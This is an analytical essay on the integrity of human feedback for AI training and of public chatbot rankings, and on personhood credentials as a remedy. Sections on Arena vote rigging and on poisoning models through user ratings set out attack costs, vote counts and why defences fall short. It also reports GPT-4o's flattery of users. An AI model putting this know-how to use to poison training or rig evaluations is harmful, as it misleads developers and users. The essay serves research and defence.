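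A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various companies, said they sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst. Cox doesn't say whether OpenAI is one of those companies. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but said, in the part of the quotation that Slashdot reproduces, that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". This account comes from one anonymous person, and nothing shows how common the practice is. A ban on AI wouldn't stop it, and such ratings would meet all four conditions for human origin, so human origin doesn't guarantee good faith.

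### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, an older rival of Mercor, for $14 billion in 2025. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme, which helped to train Google's AI systems, called for contractors with authority in their fields. In 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported, based on internal documents, that spam had overrun the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* quotes the documents' description of the spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

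The last item is the most relevant here because developers pay for an expert's reasoning to teach a model something it can't yet do well. If GPT wrote the reasoning, Google was paying for output with the habits and mistakes of a competitor's model, labeled as human expertise.

The documents are good evidence that there was spam, but the claims about its scale come mostly from former contractors whom *Inc.* did not name. One of them, who had managed a queue of work and approved submissions, said that nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees the client required. They also said that there were too few people to track down spammers, and that the department that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid.

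Scale AI's spokesperson replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before customers received anything. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, *Inc.* only asked whether the spam had degraded Google's data. The documents can't settle this, because a record of the spam Scale AI caught doesn't show how much it missed.

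Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Managers advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are now not allowed to use detectors of this kind. Various Scale AI memos and guidelines contained instructions to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Banning a country shuts out honest experts along with spammers, and it gives people there a reason to work through an account registered somewhere else.

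### The trade in verified accounts

People trade in accounts for paid AI training work on Facebook and WhatsApp. Two reporters followed these traders for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. The traders dealt in accounts at Outlier, a Scale AI platform that collects a contractor's name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details before it opens an account for work. They also offered accounts at other companies, including Prolific.

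People buy and share Outlier accounts because Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns much more for the same work. Some people in poorer countries buy such an account outright. Some owners keep their account, find a "tasker" abroad to do the work, and split the pay.

The reporters first posed as a man living in Spain. A trader with a Kenyan phone number wanted to open an account in the man's name, and said he prepared ten accounts a day for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. They also tried to buy an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. They paid the agreed $70 and then another $30, but received nothing and gave up when the seller demanded $50 more.

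They then posed as a Romanian account owner who would pay a tasker 40% of the earnings. On an account like the one they had tried to buy, that would be $14 an hour for the tasker and $21 for the owner. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another offered a team of taskers, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many were Kenyan because Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, employed many people in Kenya until it closed its business there in March 2024.

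Most of this comes from traders who had reason to exaggerate, and the failed purchase suggests that some of the accounts on offer don't exist. Two of the taskers did send images of accounts they said they had worked on, though. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Nobody has published an estimate of how much training data comes from such accounts.

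AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said every contributor must pass identity verification before getting access to work, that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates flagged accounts. Verifying identity before giving access doesn't catch rented accounts, because their owners have already passed the check. The other measures may be having some effect. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said Outlier had begun to ban significantly more people.

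A tasker isn't necessarily a bad rater. One of the Kenyans offered expertise in mathematical problem-solving, and he may do the work carefully and without a chatbot. In that case the data has human origin, but it comes from someone other than the person Outlier verified. That may do the developer little harm in mathematics, but it matters more if the developer wants to know how Italians phrase a request or needs a licensed doctor. Distinctness also fails if one tasker works through several accounts. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not solve this, since people have also sold World IDs, which rest on a much stronger check.

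Some people share accounts without being part of organised crime. AlgorithmWatch describes families who take turns on one account, and delivery riders who lend theirs to undocumented migrants, sometimes for free.

### Pay, time pressure and wrongful accusation

One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, a retail expert, had to write requests that AI models would fail to answer well. The company first allowed eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't handle. This broke the rules, but she had managed without chatbots when she had more time. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands rose while the time allowed and the pay fell.

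The work is also getting harder. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week for questions the model failed. By late 2025 he could manage one at most, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about. As models improve, experts need more time to produce work that developers still want, which makes using a chatbot more tempting.

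Poor pay makes the temptation stronger. Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 data workers in the United States. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. More than half of those who had a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small and the union has an interest in the result, but the complaint about target times matches what Dzieza heard from Mercor's workers. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time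 job.

Contractors lose work so often, and with so little explanation, that an accusation of AI use can be hard to tell from an ordinary cut. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026) that seven projects on four platforms hired and dropped her between February and April 2026. Workers on Surge AI's platform often learn that they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes earning $20 to $30 for about three days of comparing pairs of model answers for Outlier. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and paid nothing.

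Companies sometimes ban contractors by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left internal files open to anyone with the link, including some that labelled workers as "cheating" and one that listed contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". Even careful reviewers would accuse many honest people if few contractors cheat. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 60% of them and wrongly suspect 2% of the rest. They would then dismiss 300 people who used AI and 190 who didn't, so 39% of those dismissed would be innocent. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

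The rule against telling suspects what raised suspicion keeps cheats from learning what to avoid, but it also makes false accusations hard to correct. An honest person doesn't know to explain that they write formally, or that they finished quickly because they know the subject.

### Do hidden model labels harm training?

There is serious evidence that feedback might not need to come from humans to train a model well. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google replaced human preference data with a language model's judgments. They gave the model a text and two summaries, and measured the probability it assigned to each summary being the better one. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to train a summariser. Human evaluators preferred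 its summaries to those of a model without this training 71% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a summariser trained on human preferences to those of the same untrained model 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two summarisers directly, they preferred each half the time.

Later work mostly agrees, with some limits. In the cost comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic preference data did better at small budgets. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected labels from both people and a language model for about 10,000 comparisons. They found that a well-chosen mixture produced a better reward model than either source alone. Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

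If a model's labels are this good, a rater who secretly copies them may do no harm to the trained model, and may even do better than a tired human. The objection is that a model's errors are more systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Labels copied from one model repeat the same mistakes, which don't cancel out as people's scattered mistakes partly do.

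The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. Let *ε* be the share of bad labels and *c* the chance that a bad label favours A. The share of labels for A, and the gap that the reward model learns, are then:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon c, \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Someone who clicks at random has *c* = 0.5. A saboteur who always enters the less popular answer has *c* = 0. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer has *c* = 1 on pairs where that answer matches the majority's and *c* = 0 where it doesn't.

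| Source of the bad labels | Gap with 20% bad labels | Gap with 40% bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Saboteur, or chatbot that disagrees with the majority | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| Chatbot that agrees with the majority | 1.29 | 1.65 |

Random clicks weaken what the reward model learns but never reverse it. Labels that always favour B reverse it once they make up 32% of the total. A few saboteurs acting separately are unlikely to reach that share, so the contractor who doubted having much effect was probably right. Raters who consult the same chatbot could reach it without coordinating, because their labels all favour the same response in each pair. This makes the reward model worse only if the majority of raters was right, and improves it where the chatbot is correct about a fact that most raters got wrong.

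In the last row of the table, the chatbot sides with the majority. This effect is easier to overlook because the answer that most people like still wins, but it wins by too much. With 40% copied labels, a 73% preference looks like an 84% one, and the tastes of the other 27% count for less. *Artificial Hivemind* provides evidence that models have this weakness as judges. It collected 25 human judgments of each item and found that models' scores matched people's less well where people disagreed. There may be little disagreement to lose on a factual question, but there is a lot on whether a story is engaging.

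A model can also pass on traits that no one would see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A contractor on an OpenAI project who consults ChatGPT feeds the output of a related model back into training. The experiments trained the second model to imitate text, so they apply more directly to written answers and reasoning traces than to ratings.

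These objections apply only to AI feedback that the developer doesn't know about. Lee and colleagues chose the model that did the labelling, wrote its instructions, corrected for its bias towards responses in one position, and knew which labels it had produced. A developer with that knowledge and control can compare a sample with human judgments, change the proportion of AI labels, or discard them if the model turns out to make consistent errors. When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which one it was, what the rater asked it, or which labels to remove. The method of Miranda and colleagues also becomes unreliable, because it depends on knowing which labels are human. It sends people the comparisons on which their judgment adds most, and some of those are hard enough that a rater short of time might well ask a chatbot.

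Hidden AI labels also weaken the evidence that AI feedback works. If some of the "human" data in a comparison came from a model, the two kinds of feedback will look more alike than they are. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because their human preference data predated ChatGPT, but researchers who buy new data can't be sure it came from people. Lee and colleagues also relied on people to judge the finished summaries. If those evaluators had secretly asked a chatbot, the even split between the two summarisers would have reflected only the chatbot's opinion, and the researchers would have had no way of knowing.

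## Fake accounts in public votes on chatbots

Some preference data comes from members of the public whom nobody has hired or vetted. The best-known source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and any votes cast after that don't count towards the public ranking. Arena publishes part of the data and shares de-identified conversations with the companies that make the models.

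Every major AI lab uses the ranking, and Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). A company therefore has good reason to want extra votes for its model. One person could supply them by voting from many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

### From votes to scores

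Arena uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models do, but it scores whole models instead of single answers, and on a different scale. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the chance that model A beats model B, where *R* is a model's score:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A wins 550 of 1,000 votes against B, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(550/450), or about 35 points, and 100 more votes for B would erase it.

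Arena fits the scores of all models together, so a vote can also affect a model that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose A beats C in 600 of 1,000 votes, B beats C in 620 of 1,000, and A and B have never been compared. With C's score set at zero, A has 70.4 points and B has 85.0. Another 34 votes for C over B would lower B's score to 70.2 and put A in first place.

### Simulated attacks on the ranking

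To favour one model, a cheater has to know which answers it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025) found that simple software could recognise most of the 22 models they tested with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks offline using records of 1.67 million Arena votes from 477,322 users.

Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of the total. But Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so the attacker would have had to request about 206,000 pairs of answers, or 66 for every useful vote. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the test four places took only 381 votes and 24,000 pairs.

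Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes on every pair, which helps for the reason shown in the example with A, B and C. When they added 20,000 votes to about 1.7 million real ones, the promoted models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker tried to influence only the comparisons that included the promoted model. This assumed that the attacker always knew which models had answered. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 existing votes, the attacker had to guess, and the average gain was three to five places.

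*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes moved many of the models up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a similar change on Arena's text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, might take about 100,000 manipulated votes. Arena's coding and search rankings have far fewer votes, so they would be easier to manipulate.

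Sometimes very few votes separate the leading models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 ratings. They searched the records for the most influential ratings, which an outsider adding votes cannot do, so the result mainly shows how narrow the lead was.

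### Has it happened?

None of these teams interfered with the live site, and there is little evidence of real attacks. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. A forum poster has claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes and made money betting on the result. Arena replied that it filters out such votes, perhaps without the voter noticing. Readers objected that Arena had described its defences but had not said that they caught these particular votes, and no public evidence settles the matter.

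In the best-documented dispute over the ranking, real people voted honestly, but for a version of Meta's Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena added the released version to the ranking and changed its rules.

### Ratings that change a trained model

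Votes can also affect the models themselves. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train on the ratings.

Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a single user who could only write requests and rate answers could change how a model answered other people after further training. In their experiments, the model learned invented facts and became more likely to write insecure code. This was a laboratory study, and there is no well-known case of such an attack on a commercial chatbot. However, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and later said that a new training signal based on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down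 ratings may have contributed.

A few hostile ratings can be enough because their effect depends on their share of the ratings on a particular subject. In the earlier example, hostile labels reversed a 73% preference once they made up 32% of the total. If only 40 honest people have rated answers on an obscure subject, 19 hostile ratings reach that share, even if the developer has millions of ratings on other subjects.

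### Why accounts do not count people

People were posing as many users at once long before chatbots. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers protect themselves against faulty or hostile members by relying on several others at once. This protection fails if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur showed that this is always possible without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination among entities".

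Resource parity means all participants have about the same resources. A network could then, for example, require each member to solve a puzzle that fully occupies one computer. Without parity, someone with the power of ten ordinary computers could pass as ten members. Coordination means all members solve the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, one computer could solve it for several identities in turn.

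A voting site could try the same approach with a task that only a person can do. People differ less in how many such tasks they can do at once than computers differ in power, so unequal capacity is less of a problem. But Arena's visitors arrive at all hours, so they wouldn't all take the test at the same time, and one person could pass it repeatedly under different names.

This leaves certification by a trusted body, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Arena runs its site centrally, but this does not identify its visitors. If it asks for an email or social media login, it relies on companies that may let one person open several accounts.

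### How much the defences help

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences and estimated what each would cost an attacker. If the attack needs *N* actions and each account may take *m* of them, the total cost is:

$$C = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N \, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

The last term is the one-time cost of software that recognises the models, at most $440 in their experiments. On a site with no defences, that would be almost the whole cost, but Arena has always had defences. It already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

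Logins make each account more expensive, and rate limits force the attacker to get more accounts. Huang and colleagues don't estimate either cost in dollars, but they do estimate that refusing to count repeated requests would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would need new recognition software for each request. For the 206,000 pairs needed to take Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first, that would be more than $450,000. The true figure is probably much lower, since the software that Min and colleagues built also worked on requests it had not been trained on.

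Anomaly detection looks for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it caught an attacker who voted at random on irrelevant pairs, but not one who imitated ordinary voters on those pairs. Publishing slightly altered scores made the imitator detectable, because the attacker then copied the alterations. But the more Arena altered the scores, the less accurate the public ranking would become.

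Min and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A more careful attacker who cast about 20% of votes normally reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept most of the gain. They also tried discarding votes against a clear favourite, regardless of which account cast them. Even the strictest version they tested let the attacker gain at least six places. This filter would also discard honest votes. If a model usually beats a rival 75% of the time, a filter that discards votes against any favourite with more than a 70% chance of winning would discard every vote from the 25% of people who prefer the rival.

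As of 2026, Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* allows each person one account and bans account sharing, bad-faith votes, payment for votes and automated access. It requires registration only for "certain features", and Arena invites visitors in its FAQ to vote as often as they like. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results.

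Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another change that may help. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. A fixed number of fake votes has less effect when there are more genuine ones. The entries from late April to October don't list any removal of fake votes, and the April policy doesn't mention them. Arena may be removing fake votes without announcing it, because describing its filters in detail would help people evade them.

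### The price of another voter

If Arena could enforce its limit of one account per person, anyone who wanted another account would need another verified person. A credential can enforce the limit without revealing the voter's name. The price of an extra vote would then be the cost of recruiting, renting or impersonating a verified person, divided by the number of votes that person may cast.

The 206,000 pairs in the simulation by Huang and colleagues show how much the number of votes matters. The account prices below are invented, with $0.50 standing for a throwaway login and $20 for a verified person:

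| Pairs allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.50 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,600 | $10,300 | $412,000 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $1,030 | $41,200 |
| 1,000 | 206 | $103 | $4,120 |

A strong identity check with a generous limit can be cheaper to defeat than a weak check with a strict limit. The limit must also cover the whole period of the attack, because someone allowed 100 pairs a day can judge 3,000 in a month. A strict limit might inconvenience few honest users, since those in the simulation data had cast only 3.5 votes on average. But Arena would lose many votes from its most active visitors. Requiring a login could also change who votes and what they ask. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

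A cost of $41,200 would probably deter a hobbyist, and perhaps someone hoping to win a bet. It is a small sum for a large AI company, which would have more to fear from being found out. Huang and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could avoid detection by hiring many real users. A company's employees or fans might do the same work without pay. Each would be a distinct person with one account, and could vote for the favoured model without reading the answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that voters log in and verify themselves, but they expect manipulation to remain hard to detect if a group shares the work or if its members vote honestly some of the time.

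Even honest votes can distort the ranking if people choose their questions strategically. When Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real votes on comparisons in Hungarian to their data, a model that did well in that language rose from 33rd place to 18th. Checking voters' identities would not prevent this. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping requests by language or subject and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions of one kind has less effect on the overall score.

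## Personhood credentials that conceal the holder's name

Arena could limit each voter to one account by asking for a passport, but people who came to chat anonymously would then have to give their names. In August 2024, Adler and 31 other researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, and several universities and internet organisations proposed personhood credentials to avoid this. The cryptography dates back to work on anonymous credentials in the 1980s, but they argue that cheap and convincing AI has made it urgent to use it. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID. The group says it endorses no particular system.

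The scheme has three parties. An issuer checks people and grants credentials, a holder keeps one, usually on a phone, and a service, such as a labelling platform, asks for evidence of it. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- Credential limit: an issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks at enrolment whether the person already has one, and it either makes credentials expire or checks from time to time that the original holder still has them.
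- Unlinkable pseudonymity: a service learns only that the holder has a valid credential and, if the holder agrees, that they have not used it there before. Nobody, including the issuer, can trace the holder from one service to another through the credential.

Passport uploads can meet the first requirement but fail the second. A separate email address for every site does roughly the reverse.

### From enrolment to a refused account

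Suppose an annotator called Marta enrols with an issuer that accepts passports. Her phone generates a random secret and a matching public key. The issuer examines the passport, marks its number as used and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key belongs to which passport. If Marta returns with the same passport, the issuer finds the number and turns her away. Adler and colleagues warn that if the issuer stored the time of enrolment next to both the passport number and the key, the matching times could reveal which key is hers.

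Marta then registers on a labelling platform. If she showed the platform her public key, it could compare keys with other services and track her across them. Instead, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the secret behind one of the keys on the list. If the list has a million keys, the platform learns that she is one of a million people.

That proof would not stop her from registering twice, because two such proofs do not reveal whether they came from the same person. The phone therefore also computes a per-service pseudonym from her secret and the service's name. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, sketch several ways to do this for the European Union's planned identity wallet. (Two of the three are also affiliated with Google.) In one version, a hash function *H* turns the service's name into a number-like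 object, and the phone raises it to the power of the secret *s*:

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{service name})^{s}$$

In an example with small numbers, the phone divides the result by 23 and keeps only the remainder. The labelling platform's name becomes 2 and a survey platform's name becomes 3. Marta's secret is 7, and another annotator, Tomas, has 9 as his secret.

| | Labelling platform | Survey platform |
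|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2⁷ = 128, remainder 13 | 3⁷ = 2,187, remainder 2 |
| Tomas | 2⁹ = 512, remainder 6 | 3⁹ = 19,683, remainder 18 |

The zero-knowledge proof also covers this calculation, so Marta cannot make up a pseudonym. 13 is new to the platform, so it opens an account for her. A week later she tries again with a new email address, but her phone can only produce 13 again, and the platform refuses her without learning her name. Her pseudonym on the survey platform is 2, and the two platforms cannot tell from 13 and 2 that both belong to the same person.

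With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret until one gave 13. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method of finding the secret is practical on today's computers. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could break this version and then link pseudonyms that services had stored years earlier. Versions without this weakness exist but need more computation.

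The platform now shows Marta two answers to compare. She pastes both into a chatbot, copies its verdict and enters −2. The platform accepts the grade because her credential is valid and she has only one account.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since people can verify themselves and then hand the account to an AI agent. A service that forbids this would have to look for other signs, such as activity at all hours. Adler and colleagues reply that one person can at least misuse only one account instead of hundreds. This is a good answer for a public vote with a strict limit per account, but a weaker one for paid labelling, where one account may submit thousands of grades and many people who copy the same chatbot can reverse what a reward model learns.

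### Lost phones and second issuers

An issuer that knew Marta's secret could compute her pseudonym at every service and look her up there. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore have the phone send the issuer only a commitment to the secret. The issuer signs this commitment, which hides the secret but prevents Marta from changing it later. The researchers also want to tie the service's name to the website's certificate, so that one site cannot request Marta's pseudonym for another.

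If Marta loses her phone, these protections make her credential hard to replace. An issuer that never recorded which key was hers cannot cancel it. If the issuer gives her a new key anyway, she may have two working credentials, and if it refuses, she is locked out. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates so that a lost credential soon stops working. But if each renewal came with a new secret, Marta's pseudonym at the labelling platform would change. She would lose her work history there, and an annotator whom the platform had banned could come back. Mayrhofer and colleagues avoid this by having the issuer ensure that each person keeps the same secret when renewing.

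Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single one controls access. Marta could then hold a credential from each, and a platform that accepted three issuers might give her three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred. In the HelpSteer3 example, however, three accounts among five raters were enough to determine a grade. If a platform picks five raters at random from 6,400, the chance that all three of Marta's accounts receive the same item is about one in four billion. If it picks from 20 Hungarian speakers, the chance is about one in 114 for each item, so she would be able to determine a grade fairly soon.

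### Ways to establish personhood

The cryptography can show only what the issuer established at enrolment. Adler and colleagues compare documents, biometrics and vouching as enrolment checks, and mention in-person gatherings as a way to start a vouching network.

| Method | What it supports | Whom it tends to exclude | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A state has registered this person, normally once | People without papers, including many refugees | The state, which can refuse documents |
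| Biometrics | This body has not enrolled before, within the scanner's error rate | People far from a scanner or hard to scan | Whoever makes the scanners and keeps the data |
| Vouching | Existing members believe this person is real | People who know no members | The first trusted members |
| In-person gatherings | One body was in one place at a set time | People who cannot travel or get time off | Local organisers, who count heads |

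Many passports contain a chip with government-signed data. A private issuer can check that signature and issue a credential based on it without running its own identity system. Identity cards in the United States often lack such a chip, so online checks there rely on photos or video, which AI can fake.

Nearly everyone has a face, irises and fingerprints, so biometrics can reach people who have no identity documents. They still exclude some people, though fewer than document checks do. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people and reviewed 15 existing systems for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, and one interviewee told them that construction work had worn down his father's fingerprints. Outsiders also struggle to verify that a company's scanner does only what the company claims.

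Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have enrolled only once. Marta's colleagues could honestly vouch for one of her accounts, and her football club for another. Ide and Sharma found users of BrightID, a system that analyses people's social connections, complaining that they did not know enough members to get verified. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video, made members' faces public. It had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

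In-person gatherings limit each person to one credential by having everyone attend at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. This meets Douceur's condition that identities be tested simultaneously. Attendees don't need identity documents or biometric scans, but the organisers have to repeat the gathering for newcomers, and a dishonest organiser could register people who never came.

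### Government wallets in late 2026

The largest government project in this area is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for proving one's identity and storing official documents. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so in mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official as saying in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch was likely in the first half of 2027. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Germany plans to release its app, "d-you", in January 2027.

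The wallet could become the basis of a personhood credential, though Mayrhofer and colleagues treat a limit on accounts as a secondary goal. They want people to be able to hold several pseudonyms at one service, for example to separate family purchases on Amazon from business orders. Their design can still enforce a limit, because the phone adds an index number to the service's name before computing the pseudonym. A service that accepts only index 1 gets one pseudonym per person.

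It is disputed whether services will have to accept pseudonyms in place of identity data. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has argued that pseudonyms should be the default, with services receiving identity data only when a particular use requires it. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works objected to a draft EU rule under which the wallet would send a service the pseudonym together with any identity data the service requested. If that data included the holder's name, the pseudonym would not protect them.

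In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement to the German parliament, group members Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) list the lack of pseudonyms among the defects of Germany's bill. They also explain that every service must register before using the wallet, but that each country may decide whether to check if the service asks for more data than it needs. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026), other experts at the same hearing in October shared the worry about over-identification. A labelling platform that was allowed to ask for names would have little reason to accept less.

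### Objections and replies

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a service that requires credentials may exclude them. Adler and colleagues reply that services should ask for credentials only for extra features, and that several issuers with different entry requirements would reach more people. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and that some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get. Credentials might also help honest annotators in the countries from which Scale AI rejected contributors, since a platform that can permanently ban one spammer has less reason to ban a country. But people without passports would depend on issuers that use biometrics or vouching, and platforms might not accept those issuers' credentials.

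The main reason for wanting several issuers is that an issuer without competitors could dictate terms, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Adler and colleagues also suggest independent audits and a consortium modelled on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Large services would also have power, because a credential that no major site accepts is not much of an alternative. Adler and colleagues offer less on this problem. They say a service should try to accept credentials that most of its users can get, and they call for more research.

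Adler and colleagues want credentials to remain optional for basic services, but by their own reasoning about AI agents, this may not last. They argue that trustworthy people will choose to have their agents verified, so an agent without verification will come to look suspicious. The same logic applies to people. Suppose 95 of 100 honest annotators show a credential, and 20 fake accounts cannot. Of the 25 accounts without a credential, 20 are fake, so a buyer may well refuse them all. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people who decline to verify themselves could find their contributions discounted, but they do not explain how to keep the credential voluntary once most people have it.

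Adler and colleagues expect a limited supply to raise the price of stolen or sold credentials, and they point out that someone who sells their only credential gives up its use everywhere. This may deter people from selling a whole credential, but it does much less to deter owners from lending an Outlier account to a tasker. Per-service pseudonyms make such lending safer for the owner. Someone who never intended to label data risks a ban at one platform, and no other service can learn of it through the credential. Regular re-authentication would make lending harder, but Adler and colleagues concede that it is difficult to do privately.

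The cryptography also protects only the credential. A website can still recognise a visitor's browser, and a dishonest site could falsely claim that visitors must upload an identity card to renew the credential. Standard renewal procedures would make such a request easier to recognise. People may still hold back opinions for fear of being traced. The paper recommends audits and open-source software but does not explain how a person without training in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises.

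### What people wanted from a credential

Interviews by Ide and Sharma in October 2024 suggest that such doubts would be common. The 23 participants watched a video explaining personhood credentials and then discussed using them for banking, healthcare, social media, chatbots and other services. Most had a technical background, so the general public would probably understand the scheme less well. One woman said she would rather stay with email because she knew what data it involved and could not tell how much privacy an iris scan left her. Another worried that issuers would gain power they could later abuse.

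Overall, participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by nonprofits. For social media and chatbots, however, some participants preferred private companies, and one did not want to give the government "another layer of surveillance". The most popular form of proof for chatbots was a phone number, which Adler and colleagues reject as evidence of personhood because one person can easily get several.

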